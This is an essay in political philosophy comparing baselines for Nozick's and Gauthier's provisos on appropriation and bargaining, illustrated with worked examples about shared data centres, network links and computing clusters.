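Other philosophers read Nozick as comparing the result of taking a thing with a world in which that thing stays unowned. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* attributes this reading to Richard Arneson and Peter Vallentyne. In the example, C would still exist and would use the data centre along with everyone else. C's jobs would crowd out some of A's, so A would earn only $2,900. The takeover then leaves A $100 better off, but only because C would have used the centre so heavily. If C had done nothing with the centre, A would have earned $3,400. As with the afternoon backup, we need to specify C's default action before we can give a verdict.

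The article rejects this reading partly because of a case from Joachim Wündisch. In it, someone tired of high timber prices claims a forest and starts logging, which lowers the price and hurts two existing logging businesses. They would have been better off if the forest had stayed unowned, but it seems strange that the newcomer would owe them compensation. This objection is weak because Nozick already excludes losses from competition, and one can exclude them with any baseline.

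Spafford considers a more general inaction baseline, which asks whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had refrained from some set of actions. He prefers the nonexistence comparison for four reasons. One is that the inaction baseline is no simpler to apply, because one might have to check every combination of the agent's actions. Another is that it is hard to say what counts as inaction, since standing still can be as deliberate as moving.

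His third reason is a case in which somebody carries O into a doorway against her will. A fire starts, and O refuses to move, so H can't get out and is badly hurt. O has done nothing since arriving, so there is no action to remove and the inaction baseline implies that she isn't responsible. But H would have escaped if O hadn't existed. The fourth reason is that a choice not to act can help explain a loss, as it does in this case, so showing that the loss would have happened without a person's actions isn't enough to clear them of responsibility.

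The doorway case is persuasive, and similar cases arise with shared computers. Suppose a technician moves C's stalled job onto a machine that A needs, and C refuses to let anyone remove it. C didn't put the job there, but C's refusal now keeps A from working. The argument from simplicity is weaker, because Spafford acknowledges that his comparison may no longer be easier than the alternative once he has to remove a person while keeping all the effects of that person's earlier actions.

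### If somebody else owned it

G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving things unowned. People might have done better under some other arrangement, so showing that they are better off than with no ownership doesn't justify the arrangement they have. A would earn $3,200 if the three users owned the data centre jointly, and $3,500 if B had taken it. On Cohen's view, A need not accept $3,000 just because it is more than A would get in a world without property.

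Cohen also thought that Nozick neglected power relations between people. After the takeover, A needs C's permission to run a job. A might reasonably mind this even if A earned more than before, and comparing A's income before and after the takeover would not reflect it.

*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, argues against joint ownership as an alternative to private ownership. If each joint owner can veto any use, every additional owner makes it harder to do anything, whereas every additional private owner is another person A can rent from or work for. The argument is strong against vetoes in a large group, since three thousand users could hardly run a data centre if each had a veto. But joint owners could decide by majority vote, and the argument doesn't explain why C should own the centre rather than B.

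The article accepts Cohen's criticism and gives up the proviso. Following Jan Narveson, it argues that whoever gets to an unowned thing first may keep it, like someone who takes an empty seat in a cinema. This rule needs no baseline, but it would let one person claim the only pond in the desert. The article concedes this weakness but replies that such cases are unlikely.

Attas instead thinks that critics who compare whole systems of property concede too much to Nozick, because the proviso is meant to ensure that people get something in return for the freedom they lose, not to show that private property is the best system. On this view, C can't defend the takeover by praising private property, and A must do more than describe a better system to defeat it.

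But Attas thinks it can matter that someone else would have been a better owner. He argues that C does more than fail to help A, because C's takeover prevents B's. That is his answer to a libertarian who says C has no duty to give A the benefits of B's ownership. On his test, C's takeover harms A if B would have taken the centre and charged less had C never existed. In that case the absence baseline would be $3,500, not $3,400.

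This only covers alternatives that would actually have come about. Cohen's objection also covers arrangements that people could have chosen but probably wouldn't have. If everyone may compare their situation with the arrangement that would suit them best, A can cite A's ownership and B can cite B's, and no arrangement will satisfy them both. Cohen could accept this, since he was trying to show that Nozick's defence of private ownership fails, but it means that his objection doesn't provide a workable baseline by itself.

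### Whether almost nothing can be owned

Spafford concludes that almost nobody has ever come to own land or any other natural resource by taking it. Someone who claims a beach fails his test by keeping out people who would have enjoyed it and who get nothing from its development. Even someone who saves a fish pond from overfishing fails the test if one person wanted to eat fish only for the next few weeks.

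To extend this to nearly everything, Spafford adds a condition about how owners might use their rights. Suppose an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every morning. The hiker's sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever, and she would rather not swim at all than have that happen, so she is better off if the explorer bans swimming altogether. But as owner, the explorer could instead allow one swim and forbid the rest, leaving her with soapy water and no more swimming. Spafford holds that the claim fails because ownership would give the explorer this power, whether or not the explorer ever uses it.

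The data centre fails for the same reason. Even if C charged a very low rent, C could, as the owner, let everyone else in free and exclude only A. Nobody could do that if C had never existed.

According to Schmidtz, hardly anyone believes that a particular taking can leave nobody worse off when things are scarce. That is a good reason to think Nozick didn't intend such a strict baseline, since he expected markets to pass his test. It is a weaker reason to reject the strict baseline itself, because the argument is partly about whether existing property is justified. Attas concludes that any version of the proviso is either implausible or too weak to support the property rights that libertarians want.

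The result also depends on whether we judge C only by what C actually does or also by what C has the power to do. If we keep the absence baseline but judge C only by what C actually does, C could satisfy the proviso by cutting A's rent by $400 a month, as long as nobody else lost out. If we keep Spafford's extra condition but compare with a world without property, C might satisfy the proviso without cutting the rent, because A could probably find other work if C shut A out, and would still earn far more than $300. The conclusion that almost nothing can be owned requires both a high baseline and a ban on any power that could leave someone below it.

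Someone who finds the conclusion too extreme could therefore keep the baseline and give owners fewer powers. C might get the right to manage the centre and charge for it, but not to exclude A or to charge more than the repairs are worth to A. Spafford considers this option, but he doubts that one can explain why owners shouldn't be free to permit whatever they like, and he thinks the remaining rights might be too few to satisfy libertarians. The second objection matters little to anyone who isn't trying to defend full private ownership, and operators of shared machines routinely grant limited rights of this kind.

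People can also use things without owning them. Cohen, in a later exchange with Narveson, remarks that someone swimming in an unowned pond needs others not to interfere, but doesn't need to own the water. Spafford also allows people to use unowned things, subject to others' claims to a fair share of the benefits. If C fails the test for owning the data centre, the centre stays open and C can keep using it with everyone else. The absence baseline is therefore easier to accept as a condition on ownership than as a rule for use, which would keep everybody off a full machine.

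## Gauthier's ban on gaining by worsening others

A rule based on the absence baseline would keep everyone off a full link. The philosopher David Gauthier avoids this result by adding a second comparison. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he presents morality as a bargain that rational people would accept to further their own interests. The bargain would be unfair if some of them brought gains they had made by taking advantage of the others, so he first limits what people may bring. His proviso, as Lehning quotes it in *Right constraints?* (1990), "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Someone who makes others worse off without gaining from them doesn't break this rule.

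### Two people, two absences

Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, separate the proviso into two comparisons. C breaks it in dealing with A if and only if

1. A would be better off in C's absence than A is when C acts as it does, and
2. C is better off than it would be in A's absence.

Each comparison removes a different person. We can't measure C's gain by removing C, because C wouldn't be there to do better or worse. Gauthier counts people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. He forbids worsening someone's situation but not failing to improve it, so Batman may keep his golf clubs rather than give them away.

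Gauthier's example is two people who fish along the same river. The one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the fish downstream. The downstream fisher would catch more if the polluter weren't there, so the first condition holds. But the polluter would have used the river for waste even if nobody had lived downstream, and gains nothing from having a neighbour there. The second condition fails, so the proviso allows the pollution. Hubin and Lambeth remark that many people would conclude that the proviso is too weak. Gauthier accepts the result because he wants to rule out taking advantage of people, which the polluter isn't doing.

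A landowner called Pickles did something that looks similar but fails the test. *The Right to Exploit*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how Pickles lawfully diverted a stream so that he could charge a high price for letting it flow into a town's reservoir. The town would have had the water without him, and he could profit from diverting it only because the town was there. Gijs van Donselaar, the book's author, says Pickles was trying to be a parasite, under a definition of parasitism that van Donselaar derives from Gauthier.

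C isn't taking advantage of A when it takes 60 of the 90 Mbps on the shared link, because it would get more if A were absent. C's four connections would then share the link with only B's one, and C would have 72 Mbps. C does resemble the polluter in leaving A worse off, since A has 15 Mbps and would have 45 without C.

The verdict changes if the users supply the capacity themselves. For example, if each subscription pays for 30 Mbps, removing a user also removes 30 Mbps from the link.

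| Who supplies the capacity | A's speed with C, and without | C's speed with A, and without | Gauthier's proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator provides 90 Mbps whoever joins | 15, 45 | 60, 72 | allows C's use |
| Each user pays for 30 Mbps | 15, 30 | 60, 48 | forbids C's use |

A gets 15 Mbps and C gets 60 in both rows, but in the second row A paid for part of the capacity C gets.

Gauthier also states the proviso as a rule that nobody may make others worse off unless there is no other way to avoid a loss of one's own. He thought Nozick's version was too strict without this exception, because sometimes somebody has to lose. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, adds from Gauthier's book that people who have to worsen others' situation to protect their own must keep the others' loss as small as possible, and that people who are bound to lose may keep their own loss as small as possible.

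These two ways of stating the proviso can conflict. If the upstream fisher could bury the waste just as easily, polluting isn't necessary to avoid a loss, so the version with the exception forbids it. The two-part test still allows polluting, and Hubin and Lambeth think that test is perhaps Gauthier's clearest statement of the proviso.

### From one's own hands to Eve's plot

Gauthier uses the proviso to derive rights in four steps, starting with people's rights to their own bodies and abilities. If nobody else were around, I could still use my own body and abilities but not yours. So I don't gain from your presence when I use mine, but when I use yours, I do gain from it and also stop you from using them. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to their own body and abilities.

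The second step extends this to what people produce. Suppose I cultivate a plot to eat what grows there. This may leave someone who would otherwise have cultivated it worse off, but I don't gain from that person's presence. Somebody who seizes my crop gains from my work and leaves me worse off than if they had been absent. Gauthier concludes that I have a right to full compensation, which covers my effort and the use I had planned for the crop. I don't yet own the crop, so I can't insist on its market price.

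In the third step, people who intend to trade with each other must compensate for all the costs they impose, so the polluter is no longer exempt. The polluter now profits from the damage because, as Torek explains, killing the fish downstream reduces the neighbour's catch and makes the neighbour want to buy more of the polluter's fish.

The last step leads to private property. Several families use an island in common, and Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. Gauthier argues that if she can rely on keeping a plot, she will farm it more intensively and can live better on a smaller area. Suppose ten families share 100 acres, an average of 10 each, and Eve needs only 6. The other nine families then have 94 acres, or about 10.4 each, and can also trade with her. Nobody is worse off than under common use. Anyone who tried to restore common use would be seeking a gain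 at the others' expense, so Gauthier thinks the proviso protects Eve's claim.

The baseline has changed. If Eve's family had never been on the island, the other nine would have had all 100 acres, or about 11.1 each. The nine are better off than under common use, but they still have less land than they would without her family. Lehning describes the general pattern, in which each person must end each stage with at least as much as he or she could expect from the stage before. This makes the derivation easier to complete, but it brings the risk that comes with judging each change only against the previous arrangement.

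### Permission to use, and nothing more

Torek argues that these steps give people liberties to use things but no right to keep others off them. He first objects to the second step. Suppose A farms the best plot and grows 100 bushels. C would otherwise have farmed that plot and grown 80 bushels, but now has to work poorer land that yields 60. C can take 20 bushels from A without paying, because this only brings C back to the 80 bushels C would have had without A. If A is a bad farmer and grows only 15, C can take them all.

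C doesn't have to want the crop. In one of Torek's examples, a woman who is allergic to corn seizes the corn a neighbour has grown on rich soil and burns it on her own field, which enriches its soil. She worsens the neighbour's situation, but she would have been better off without the neighbour, because she could have farmed the richer land.

Torek's objection to the last step is about the phrase "exclusive use". If it means that others have a duty to stay off Eve's plot, then Gauthier is asking whether a duty violates a moral principle, and Torek points out that only actions can violate one. If it means that others do in fact stay off, then Eve hasn't violated the proviso, but someone who interferes with her may not violate it either. Torek imagines a man called Proudhon who takes some of Eve's produce and compensates her fully for her work and the use she had planned. Eve is no worse off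 than she would be without him. Other islanders may lose some of their trade with her, but he doesn't gain from their presence.

Gauthier could reply that Proudhon should pay whatever price Eve would accept. Torek answers that Eve's baseline is how well she would do without Proudhon, and that full compensation already covers what she could have earned by selling to other people, leaving out only the extra she might have charged Proudhon himself. A defender might also say that if everyone behaves like Proudhon, Eve will stop farming intensively, which would leave them all worse off. That is a good reason for a rule against his behavior, but the proviso concerns what one person does to another, not the effects of a general practice.

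In the unowned data centre, Torek's reading would let C run jobs on any free machine but not reserve one. If A wanted the same machine, A could compete for it, and C could try to keep it. Torek thinks such a contest might settle down once each person puts effort into defending what they are using and little into seizing what others use. But he says prudence, not morality, would explain this result.

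### More than one can give everyone

Torek also mentions people trapped with a limited supply of air. Each shortens the others' lives by breathing, but hardly anyone would call that aggression. Cases with this structure create a more general problem for Gauthier's proviso than the one about property that interests Torek.

Suppose *n* users share a link with capacity K, and each could use all of it. Each would have K if the others weren't there, so giving everyone that much would take *n* × K. The three users of our link would need 270 Mbps, but it has only 90. So whenever two or more of them use the link, at least one has less than they would have alone.

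Gauthier's second condition removes this problem but creates the opposite one. If the capacity is fixed, a competitor's use of the link never makes anyone's connection faster. C therefore never gains from A's presence, and the proviso allows C to take any amount. A split of 30 Mbps each passes the test, as does one in which C takes 88 Mbps and leaves A and B with 1 each.

The exception for avoiding a loss is no more helpful, because everyone can appeal to it. C has 60 Mbps but would have 72 without A, and A has 15 but would have 45 without C, so both may try to get more. They can both open more connections until each has 30 Mbps again and the link is resending more lost data than before. The duty to keep others' losses small would stop C from slowing A for no reason, but not from taking capacity it can use.

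The proviso works much better when each user pays for 30 Mbps. Each would then have 30 Mbps alone, and 30 for each of them adds up to exactly what the link carries. It also gives a precise limit. If C opens *c* connections while A and B open one each, C's speed is

- 90*c* / (*c* + 2) with A present, and
- 60*c* / (*c* + 1) with A absent.

The first is larger whenever *c* is more than 1, and A then has less than the 30 Mbps it would have without C. So C breaks the proviso as soon as it opens a second connection, because it can only get more than 30 Mbps by using what others have brought.

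Gauthier's third step might also help with the link that the operator provides. Suppose the three users trade and must therefore compensate each other for the losses they impose, and each Mbps is worth $1 to everyone. C's presence reduces A's and B's speeds by 30 Mbps each, so C pays them $60 in total. A's presence reduces C's speed by 12 Mbps, as does B's, so C receives $24. What A and B owe each other cancels out. C ends up with speed and money worth $24, and A and B with $33 each. If C had opened only one connection, all the payments would have cancelled out and C would have had the full $30. Compensation therefore removes C's reason to open the extra connections, which the two-part test doesn't do. But it drops the second condition, since C has to pay even though it gains nothing from A's presence.

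Van Donselaar applies the test to land, another resource that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Widerquist (2005), in *Does She Exploit or Doesn't She?*, discusses Van Donselaar's example of two people on an island: Crazy, who wants to work hard, and Lazy, who doesn't. Crazy farms all the land and gives Lazy enough of the crop to live on. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs sees no exploitation, mainly because both are better off than they would be if each owned half the island and they didn't trade. According to Widerquist, Van Donselaar disagrees because Crazy would have more if Lazy didn't exist, while Lazy would be worse off without Crazy.

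By Gauthier's test, Lazy is taking advantage of Crazy. But each one's baseline is the whole island, and they can't both have it. One could equally say that Crazy is paying rent for Lazy's half. Widerquist also argues that conclusions from such examples don't carry over to a world of more than two people. The link example suggests one reason. C loses 12 Mbps to A only if B wouldn't take up the capacity freed by A's absence. If B would take all of it, C loses nothing from A's presence.

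### Cruel owners, bounty hunters and long absences

Hubin and Lambeth have a more direct reason to think the proviso allows too much. They imagine a slave owner who is horribly cruel, though less so than the only other slave owner in the area. If he weren't there, the other man would own his slaves and they would be worse off. He therefore doesn't worsen their situation in Gauthier's sense, although he profits from them. This is the problem of preemption again, with the second owner in the position of D in the queue.

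Hubin and Lambeth also think the proviso forbids too much. A bounty hunter catches someone who has injured another person and returns him for punishment. The bounty hunter gains from the culprit's existence and leaves him worse off than if nobody had found him, so the proviso forbids this even though it seems perfectly permissible. They therefore take Gauthier to be describing what justice requires when everyone complies with it, in which case nobody would have committed an injury to punish.

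A defender of Gauthier could use the same reading against the slave owner. The crueller man breaks the proviso, because his slaves would be better off if the other man owned them. If he complied and stopped owning slaves, the less cruel man would then break the proviso too, because his slaves would be free in his absence. But this argument works only because one owner is crueller. If they were equally cruel, neither man's slaves would be better off without him, so both would already comply.

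It is also unclear how long an absence to imagine. If we compare a child's life with one in which a parent never existed, even a very bad parent may leave the child no worse off, because the child wouldn't exist either. Similarly, if C built the cluster that A uses, C could delete A's jobs and still leave A better off than if C had never existed, because A would then have no cluster.

Using a short absence as the baseline causes the opposite problem. Hubin and Lambeth imagine two people who have often helped each other but now compete for the same object. The loser would have got it if the winner had been briefly absent. The winner may be better off for having beaten somebody, because it brings confidence or a reputation. If so, the winner breaks the proviso just by winning. Spafford later proposed imagining a person absent while keeping the effects of their earlier actions, which would help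 with the cluster but not with the contest.

A further objection is that the exception lets a person impose a very large loss to avoid a slight one. C could cut off A's video call with a doctor to stop its own backup from finishing a minute late. Keeping A's loss as small as possible doesn't solve this, because C might have to cut off the whole call to save that minute. Hubin and Lambeth think the proviso needs a proportionality requirement, but they don't work one out. Any such requirement would involve comparing A's loss with C's. The two-part test avoids this by comparing how each person does only with how that person would otherwise have done.

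### Whose preferences count

Gauthier measures gains and losses by people's preferences, which causes further difficulties. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a doctor who puts people into a trance every night and makes them work in his laboratory. A drug leaves them fully rested, and they never find out. He gains, and their lives seem no worse to them. Similarly, C might secretly run jobs on A's machine each night without slowing anything A does. Gauthier could reply that the victims would prefer that this not happen, so they are worse off even if they never know.

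For his proviso, Gauthier measures people's situations by how much they get of what they want, but others can shape what they want. In one example, Manny raises his children to want only to serve him, stunting their development to do so. They get more of what they want in his presence than they would in his absence, so by Gauthier's measure he hasn't worsened their situation, though he plainly takes advantage of them.

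Preferences can also turn harmless acts into violations. Old McDonald has farmed one end of a valley successfully for years when Young McDougal, a bad farmer, moves into the other end. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, then the only farmer, and last the worse of two. McDonald is therefore better off than he would be without McDougal, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald, so McDonald breaks the proviso just by farming well.

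Gauthier can answer that he meant the proviso to apply to people who take no interest in each other's affairs. Hubin and Lambeth object that even people who care only about their own gain have reason to want to be richer or stronger than their rivals, because it helps them gain more. They add that if people actually care how they compare with others, a bargain that ignores this may not seem justified to them. They report that Jan Narveson thinks the vast majority of people don't care about such comparisons, but they disagree. They seem right, at least about firms that compete for the same customers.

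But the assumption of mutual unconcern is defensible as a rule about which losses to count. Without it, people could win compensation merely by resenting someone else's success. Hubin and Lambeth's own example supports this. Two men live on separate islands, one energetic and one lazy, and neither knows that the other exists. If they have the same preferences as the two farmers, the energetic one breaks the proviso by working hard. The easiest way to avoid that verdict is to leave such preferences out, but doing so needs a justification that doesn't assume the energetic man has a right to work.

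The dispute is partly about whether such cases should count at all. Gauthier said that he trusted "theory rather than intuition". Narveson (2016), in *Social Contract*, defends this general approach, arguing that morality consists of principles that everyone would agree to given their circumstances, and that no other way of understanding it is rational. Hubin and Lambeth reply to Gauthier that their cases also cast doubt on whether rational people would accept his principles. McDonald, for example, would have to pay McDougal for permission to farm as well as he can, and it is hard to see why he would agree to such a rule.

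Lehning makes the related point that if morality comes from agreement, it is odd that the rights people bring to the bargain don't. Gauthier treats these rights as the starting point for agreement, and they reflect people's unequal natural talents. Lehning would prefer two agreements, one on what rights people start with and another on how to divide what they gain by cooperating.

Gauthier's later work gives agreement a large role. In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), he considers what kind of society people would choose if they could settle its features beforehand. He also defends Pareto-optimization over individual utility maximization. Pareto-optimization means seeking outcomes where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. On the link, this principle would count against a race to open more connections, because the race only wastes capacity. But it wouldn't count against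 C's 60 Mbps, since A and B can get more only if C gets less. To rule out C's share, the three users would have to agree on how to divide the link.

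## The proviso as the starting point of a bargain

In a bargain, the people who would do best without a deal have the least reason to give way. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and bargaining theorists measure each party's gains from there. Gauthier wants this point to be set by his proviso, which limits what people may do to each other before they bargain. His reason, as quoted by Lehning, is that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

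### Three starting points

Suppose A and C each own a small computing cluster. Either would earn $40 a day if the other didn't exist. If they pool their machines, they earn $100 a day together and can divide it as they like. A simple rule gives each of them what it would have without a deal, plus half of whatever remains:

share = own income without a deal + (100 − both incomes without a deal) / 2.

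If each would otherwise run its own cluster in peace, they have $20 left to divide, and each ends up with $50.

But perhaps C's programs can break into A's cluster and use its machines. A spends money on defences, C spends money to get past them, and C ends up with $50 a day and A with $10. As Torek explains, the economist James Buchanan calls the stable result of such a struggle the natural distribution, and he starts the bargain there. A deal would then add $40, split equally, so C gets $70 and A gets $30.

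The mathematician John Nash started instead from what would happen if both sides carried out their most effective threats. Suppose this means C jams A's network, which would reduce C's own income to $30 a day and leave A losing $20. A deal is then worth $90 more than no deal, so C gets $75 and A gets $25.

| What happens without a deal | C and A without a deal | Gain to divide | C and A with a deal |
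|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own cluster | 40 and 40 | 20 | 50 and 50 |
| C raids A's cluster | 50 and 10 | 40 | 70 and 30 |
| Both carry out their threats | 30 and −20 | 90 | 75 and 25 |

C does best in the last row, although carrying out the threat would hurt C too. Under this rule, C's share is $50 plus half the difference between C's and A's incomes without a deal, so C gains from any credible threat that would hurt A more than C.

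The raids violate Gauthier's proviso because they leave A with $10 and C with $50, when each would have $40 without the other. Carrying out the threat would pass the two-part test, because C would have only $30, but the deal C gets by making the threat fails it, because A ends up with $25 and C with $75. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, rejects both starting points, so he would begin this bargain with $40 each. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, describes the result as only a partial theory of distributive justice, because it divides only what people gain by working together. Here that gain is $20 of the $100, and the choice of baseline determines who gets the other $80.

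### Minimax relative concession

Gauthier has his own rule for dividing the gain. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. We then measure how much of its possible gain each party gives up:

relative concession = (claim − share) / (claim − income without a deal).

Minimax relative concession means choosing the deal that makes the largest of these concessions as small as possible. If A and C start with $40 each, each can claim $60. If they settle on $50 each, both give up $10 of a possible $20 gain, or half. Any other division would make one of them concede more than half. If C starts with $50 and A with $10, C can claim $90 and A can claim $50, and both again concede half if C gets $70 and A gets $30. So Gauthier's rule gives the same equal division of gains, and he and Buchanan disagree here only about the starting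 point.

The rules can differ when one party can use only a limited amount. Suppose A and C are dividing 100 processors, each worth $1 to whoever uses it, and neither gets anything without a deal. A can use at most 50, so A can claim only 50, while C can claim all 100. Under Gauthier's rule, each concedes a third of its claim, so C gets about 67 and A about 33. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives them 50 each.

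The economist Binmore defends Nash's solution in *Social Contract II* (1988). He doesn't see why the opening claims should influence the result so much when both parties can work them out in advance. Both A and C know that C won't get 100 processors.

### Whether A would keep the deal

Gauthier argues that A would be irrational to keep a bargain that started from C's raids. Once they have a deal, C stops raiding, and A gives up $20 a day compared with an equal split only because C might start again. According to Torek, Gauthier thinks this threat is unreal because resuming the raids would benefit nobody, since C would fall from $70 to $50 a day and A from $30 to $10. By paying, A would also reward C for raids that have stopped and encourage others to raid before they bargain.

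The numbers support part of this argument. If A insists on an equal split, C gets $50, at least as much as it would get by raiding. But if A offers only $45, C does better by raiding. C's ability to raid therefore guarantees it $50 but gives A no reason to pay $70.

In Buchanan's example, people can gain only by ending the struggle. Two people each receive a fixed amount of a scarce good, and each can seize the other's share or defend their own. Gauthier thinks rational cooperation would let both keep what they receive. But if A and C had nothing to gain from pooling their machines, C would get $40 from peace and $50 from raiding. C's threat to go back to raiding would then be credible, and A would have to pay C at least $10 a day to prevent the raids. Gauthier's argument works only if cooperation on equal terms is worth at least as much to the stronger party as raiding.

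Torek accepts that rational people would not bargain from a coercive starting point, but he doubts that they would let everyone keep what happened to fall on them. If a good falls on A by chance, it would have fallen on the ground without A there, and C could have picked it up. Taking the good from A therefore leaves C no better off than if A had not been there, so the proviso allows it.

Borrowed computers raise the same problem as the shared link. Suppose a university has lent each person half of its machines, but would have lent either one all the machines if the other hadn't applied. Each would earn $80 in the other's absence, but they can't both get $80 out of $100. In both cases, the absence baseline works only when people bring their own capacity.

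Torek also notices a tension in Gauthier's defence of minimax relative concession. Gauthier says that a bargainer with more at stake is under more pressure to agree, and this pressure comes from the fear of having no deal. Yet he says the same fear can't make people keep Buchanan's bargain. Gauthier could reply that talks may fail before there is a deal, whereas afterwards somebody has to choose to go back to having none. That would explain why A might break the deal later, but also why A might sign it.

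### Whether C would give up its advantage

Gauthier dismisses Nash's threats as "idle" because nobody would carry them out. Binmore replies that they can still affect the deal. Rational bargainers reach a deal, but which one depends on what they expect to happen if they don't.

This reply doesn't make every threat credible. If the talks failed, C would lose money by jamming A's network, so A has no reason to believe that threat unless C has bound itself to carry it out. Binmore stresses that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, so he doesn't use Nash's threats in his own theory of the social contract. A threat to raid is credible without a commitment because C profits from raiding. Binmore also doubts that bargainers can choose their starting position, and he finds Gauthier's reasons for the proviso ad hoc. If C really can raid A's cluster, it is hard to see why a self-interested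 C would bargain as if it couldn't.

The timing of the raids also matters. Binmore distinguishes an impasse, in which the parties are still negotiating, from an exit, in which one of them leaves for good. In a wage dispute, the impasse is the strike, and the exit is the worker's next-best job. Binmore uses Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which two parties take turns making offers. When they are equally patient, they split the gains over the impasse equally, and what each could get by leaving only sets a minimum for that party's share.

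If C raids A's cluster throughout the talks, C again gets $70 and A gets $30. But if both run their own clusters during the talks and C would raid only after walking out, they get $50 each. C's ability to raid doesn't change this split because C already gets as much as it would by raiding. If raiding were worth $55 to C, C would get $55 and A would get $45. Protecting A only during the talks might therefore still improve A's terms a great deal.

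A fair starting point doesn't guarantee an equal division either. In Rubinstein's model, the less patient party gets less. If A discounts the future at twice C's rate, A gets a third of the gain. If both start from $40, C would end up with about $53 and A with about $47.

Binmore also explains how people who don't trust each other might give up their advantages gradually. He imagines managers and workers who can't easily recover a privilege once they have surrendered it. They move towards the agreed outcome in small steps, chosen so that neither side would gain by reopening the talks. C could likewise reduce its raids until it has $60 and A has $20. If they bargained again from there, C would still end up with $70 and A with $30. But if C gave up its means of raiding all at once, they would each be back at $40, and A could demand $50. Gauthier may be right that nobody will pay for a threat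 that no longer exists, but C can avoid relying on such payments by disarming slowly.

One reason for C to accept less is that it may not always be the stronger party. Weikard (1997), in *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice*, describes an argument by Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan that powerful people might grant rights to the weak as insurance. If C expects to be the weaker party half the time, unequal deals will give it $50 a day on average, so a cautious C would prefer the guaranteed $50 from equal terms. But if C expects to be weaker only one time in ten, its average is $66, and equal terms look like expensive insurance. Weikard adds that the argument assumes nobody can renegotiate after gaining or losing power.

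Binmore uses Nash's solution to predict what self-interested people would agree to, and says it has no merit as an ethical concept. He could therefore predict a split of $70 and $30 without calling it fair. Gauthier can't dismiss such predictions as irrelevant, because he wants to show that rational people would accept moral limits out of self-interest.

### Never having met, or failing to agree

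Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off. But he thinks "worse off" should be measured against what would happen if the parties failed to agree, not against what would have happened if they had never met. An offer of $30 leaves A $10 worse off than if it had never met C, but $20 better off than if C keeps raiding. If A holds out for Gauthier's terms and C refuses them, A loses that $20 every day. Viminitz says the difference between the two comparisons is often a matter of life and death. It could be if the unfair offer is someone's only source of food or medicine.

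His comparison is the right one for advising A whether to sign, but it is a poor test of how C has treated A, because C's own raids determine what A would have without a deal. Suppose the raids left A with nothing instead of $10, while C still had $50. An equal division of the gain would then give C $75 and A $25. A would be $5 worse off than under the previous deal, yet its gain from signing would be $25 instead of $20.

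### Agreeing on a standard of fairness

A could also refuse on principle. Gauthier thinks it is rational to reject any deal that gives one less than a fair share, because people who accept anything invite others to demand more. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman object that an individual who refuses unfair deals loses business but hardly changes how others behave, so it is better to let other people refuse.

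Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, suggests that people should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms. If nearly everyone did this, a person who accepted unfair terms would gain unfair partners but lose fair ones. But the same policy would support almost any standard of fairness that people happened to share.

For Koons, choosing a standard is therefore mainly a coordination problem. In his simplest example, two people get 3 and 2 if they both adopt one standard, 2 and 3 if they both adopt the other, and nothing if they adopt different ones. Each prefers a different standard but would accept the other person's rather than have no deal. People in this position tend to choose whatever stands out, as two people who had forgotten to arrange a meeting place in New York might both try Times Square at noon. Past practice often stands out, so a society may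 keep its standard of fairness even if outsiders find it arbitrary.

Koons considers a practical argument for Gauthier's starting point. If people measure gains from a lawless struggle, everyone has a reason to prepare for one and wastes money on attack and defence, so they would do better to agree on a peaceful starting point. Koons replies that the struggle could be purely hypothetical. An arbitrator could estimate how C and A would do in one from their natural abilities, ignoring anything they had spent on attack or defence. If the estimate were $50 for C and $10 for A, the arbitrator would award C $70 and A $30. Neither would have a reason to prepare for a real fight, because doing so wouldn't change the award.

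This shows that one can avoid the waste without adopting Gauthier's starting point. But Koons also says that a workable standard must be simple and easy to apply with limited information. A starting point of 40 and 40 does better on that test, because anyone can run the two clusters separately and see what they earn, while the likely result of an imaginary struggle would be much easier to dispute.

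With three or more people, the starting point also depends on who bargains together. In another of Koons's examples, three people can take either 2 each or 3, 3 and 1.5. If they bargain separately, each starts from 0 and can claim up to 4. Taking 2 each gives everyone half their possible gain, so Gauthier's rule favours it.

Suppose the first two join forces before the talks. They can get 1 each without the third person, so they start from 1, and they can claim up to 5. Taking 2 each would give them only a quarter of their possible gain. A division of 3, 3 and 1.5 gives them half, and the third person three eighths. Gauthier's rule minimizes the largest concession, so it now favours the unequal division. The two have moved the baseline without raiding or threatening anyone, by removing the third person from both their calculations at once.

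### Comparing rules without a starting point

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is based on which principles people could reasonably reject, so it needs no disagreement point. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks it rests on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles. He calls this kind of justification interactive because whether one person's reasons are strong enough to reject a principle depends on others' reasons for wanting it. Gauthier's view is not interactive in this sense.

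Suppose one principle lets people bargain from the results of their raids and another forbids it. Under the first, C gets $70 and A gets $30. Under the second, each gets $50. Each would lose $20 under the other's preferred principle, so the size of the loss doesn't settle which principle to adopt. But A would be left with $30 and C with $50, and everyone else has a reason to want protection from raids. C's main reason for rejecting the ban is that it is good at raiding. That reason seems too weak, and we can conclude this without imagining a world without C.

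The two approaches differ more when A is poor for some other reason. Suppose nobody raids anyone, but A's machines are so old that A would earn only $10 alone, while C would earn $50. Gauthier's method gives C $70 and A $30, because C has not worsened A's situation. On Scanlon's approach, A can still object to a principle that leaves it with so little. C may have a good answer, such as having paid for better machines, but A's objection counts from the beginning.

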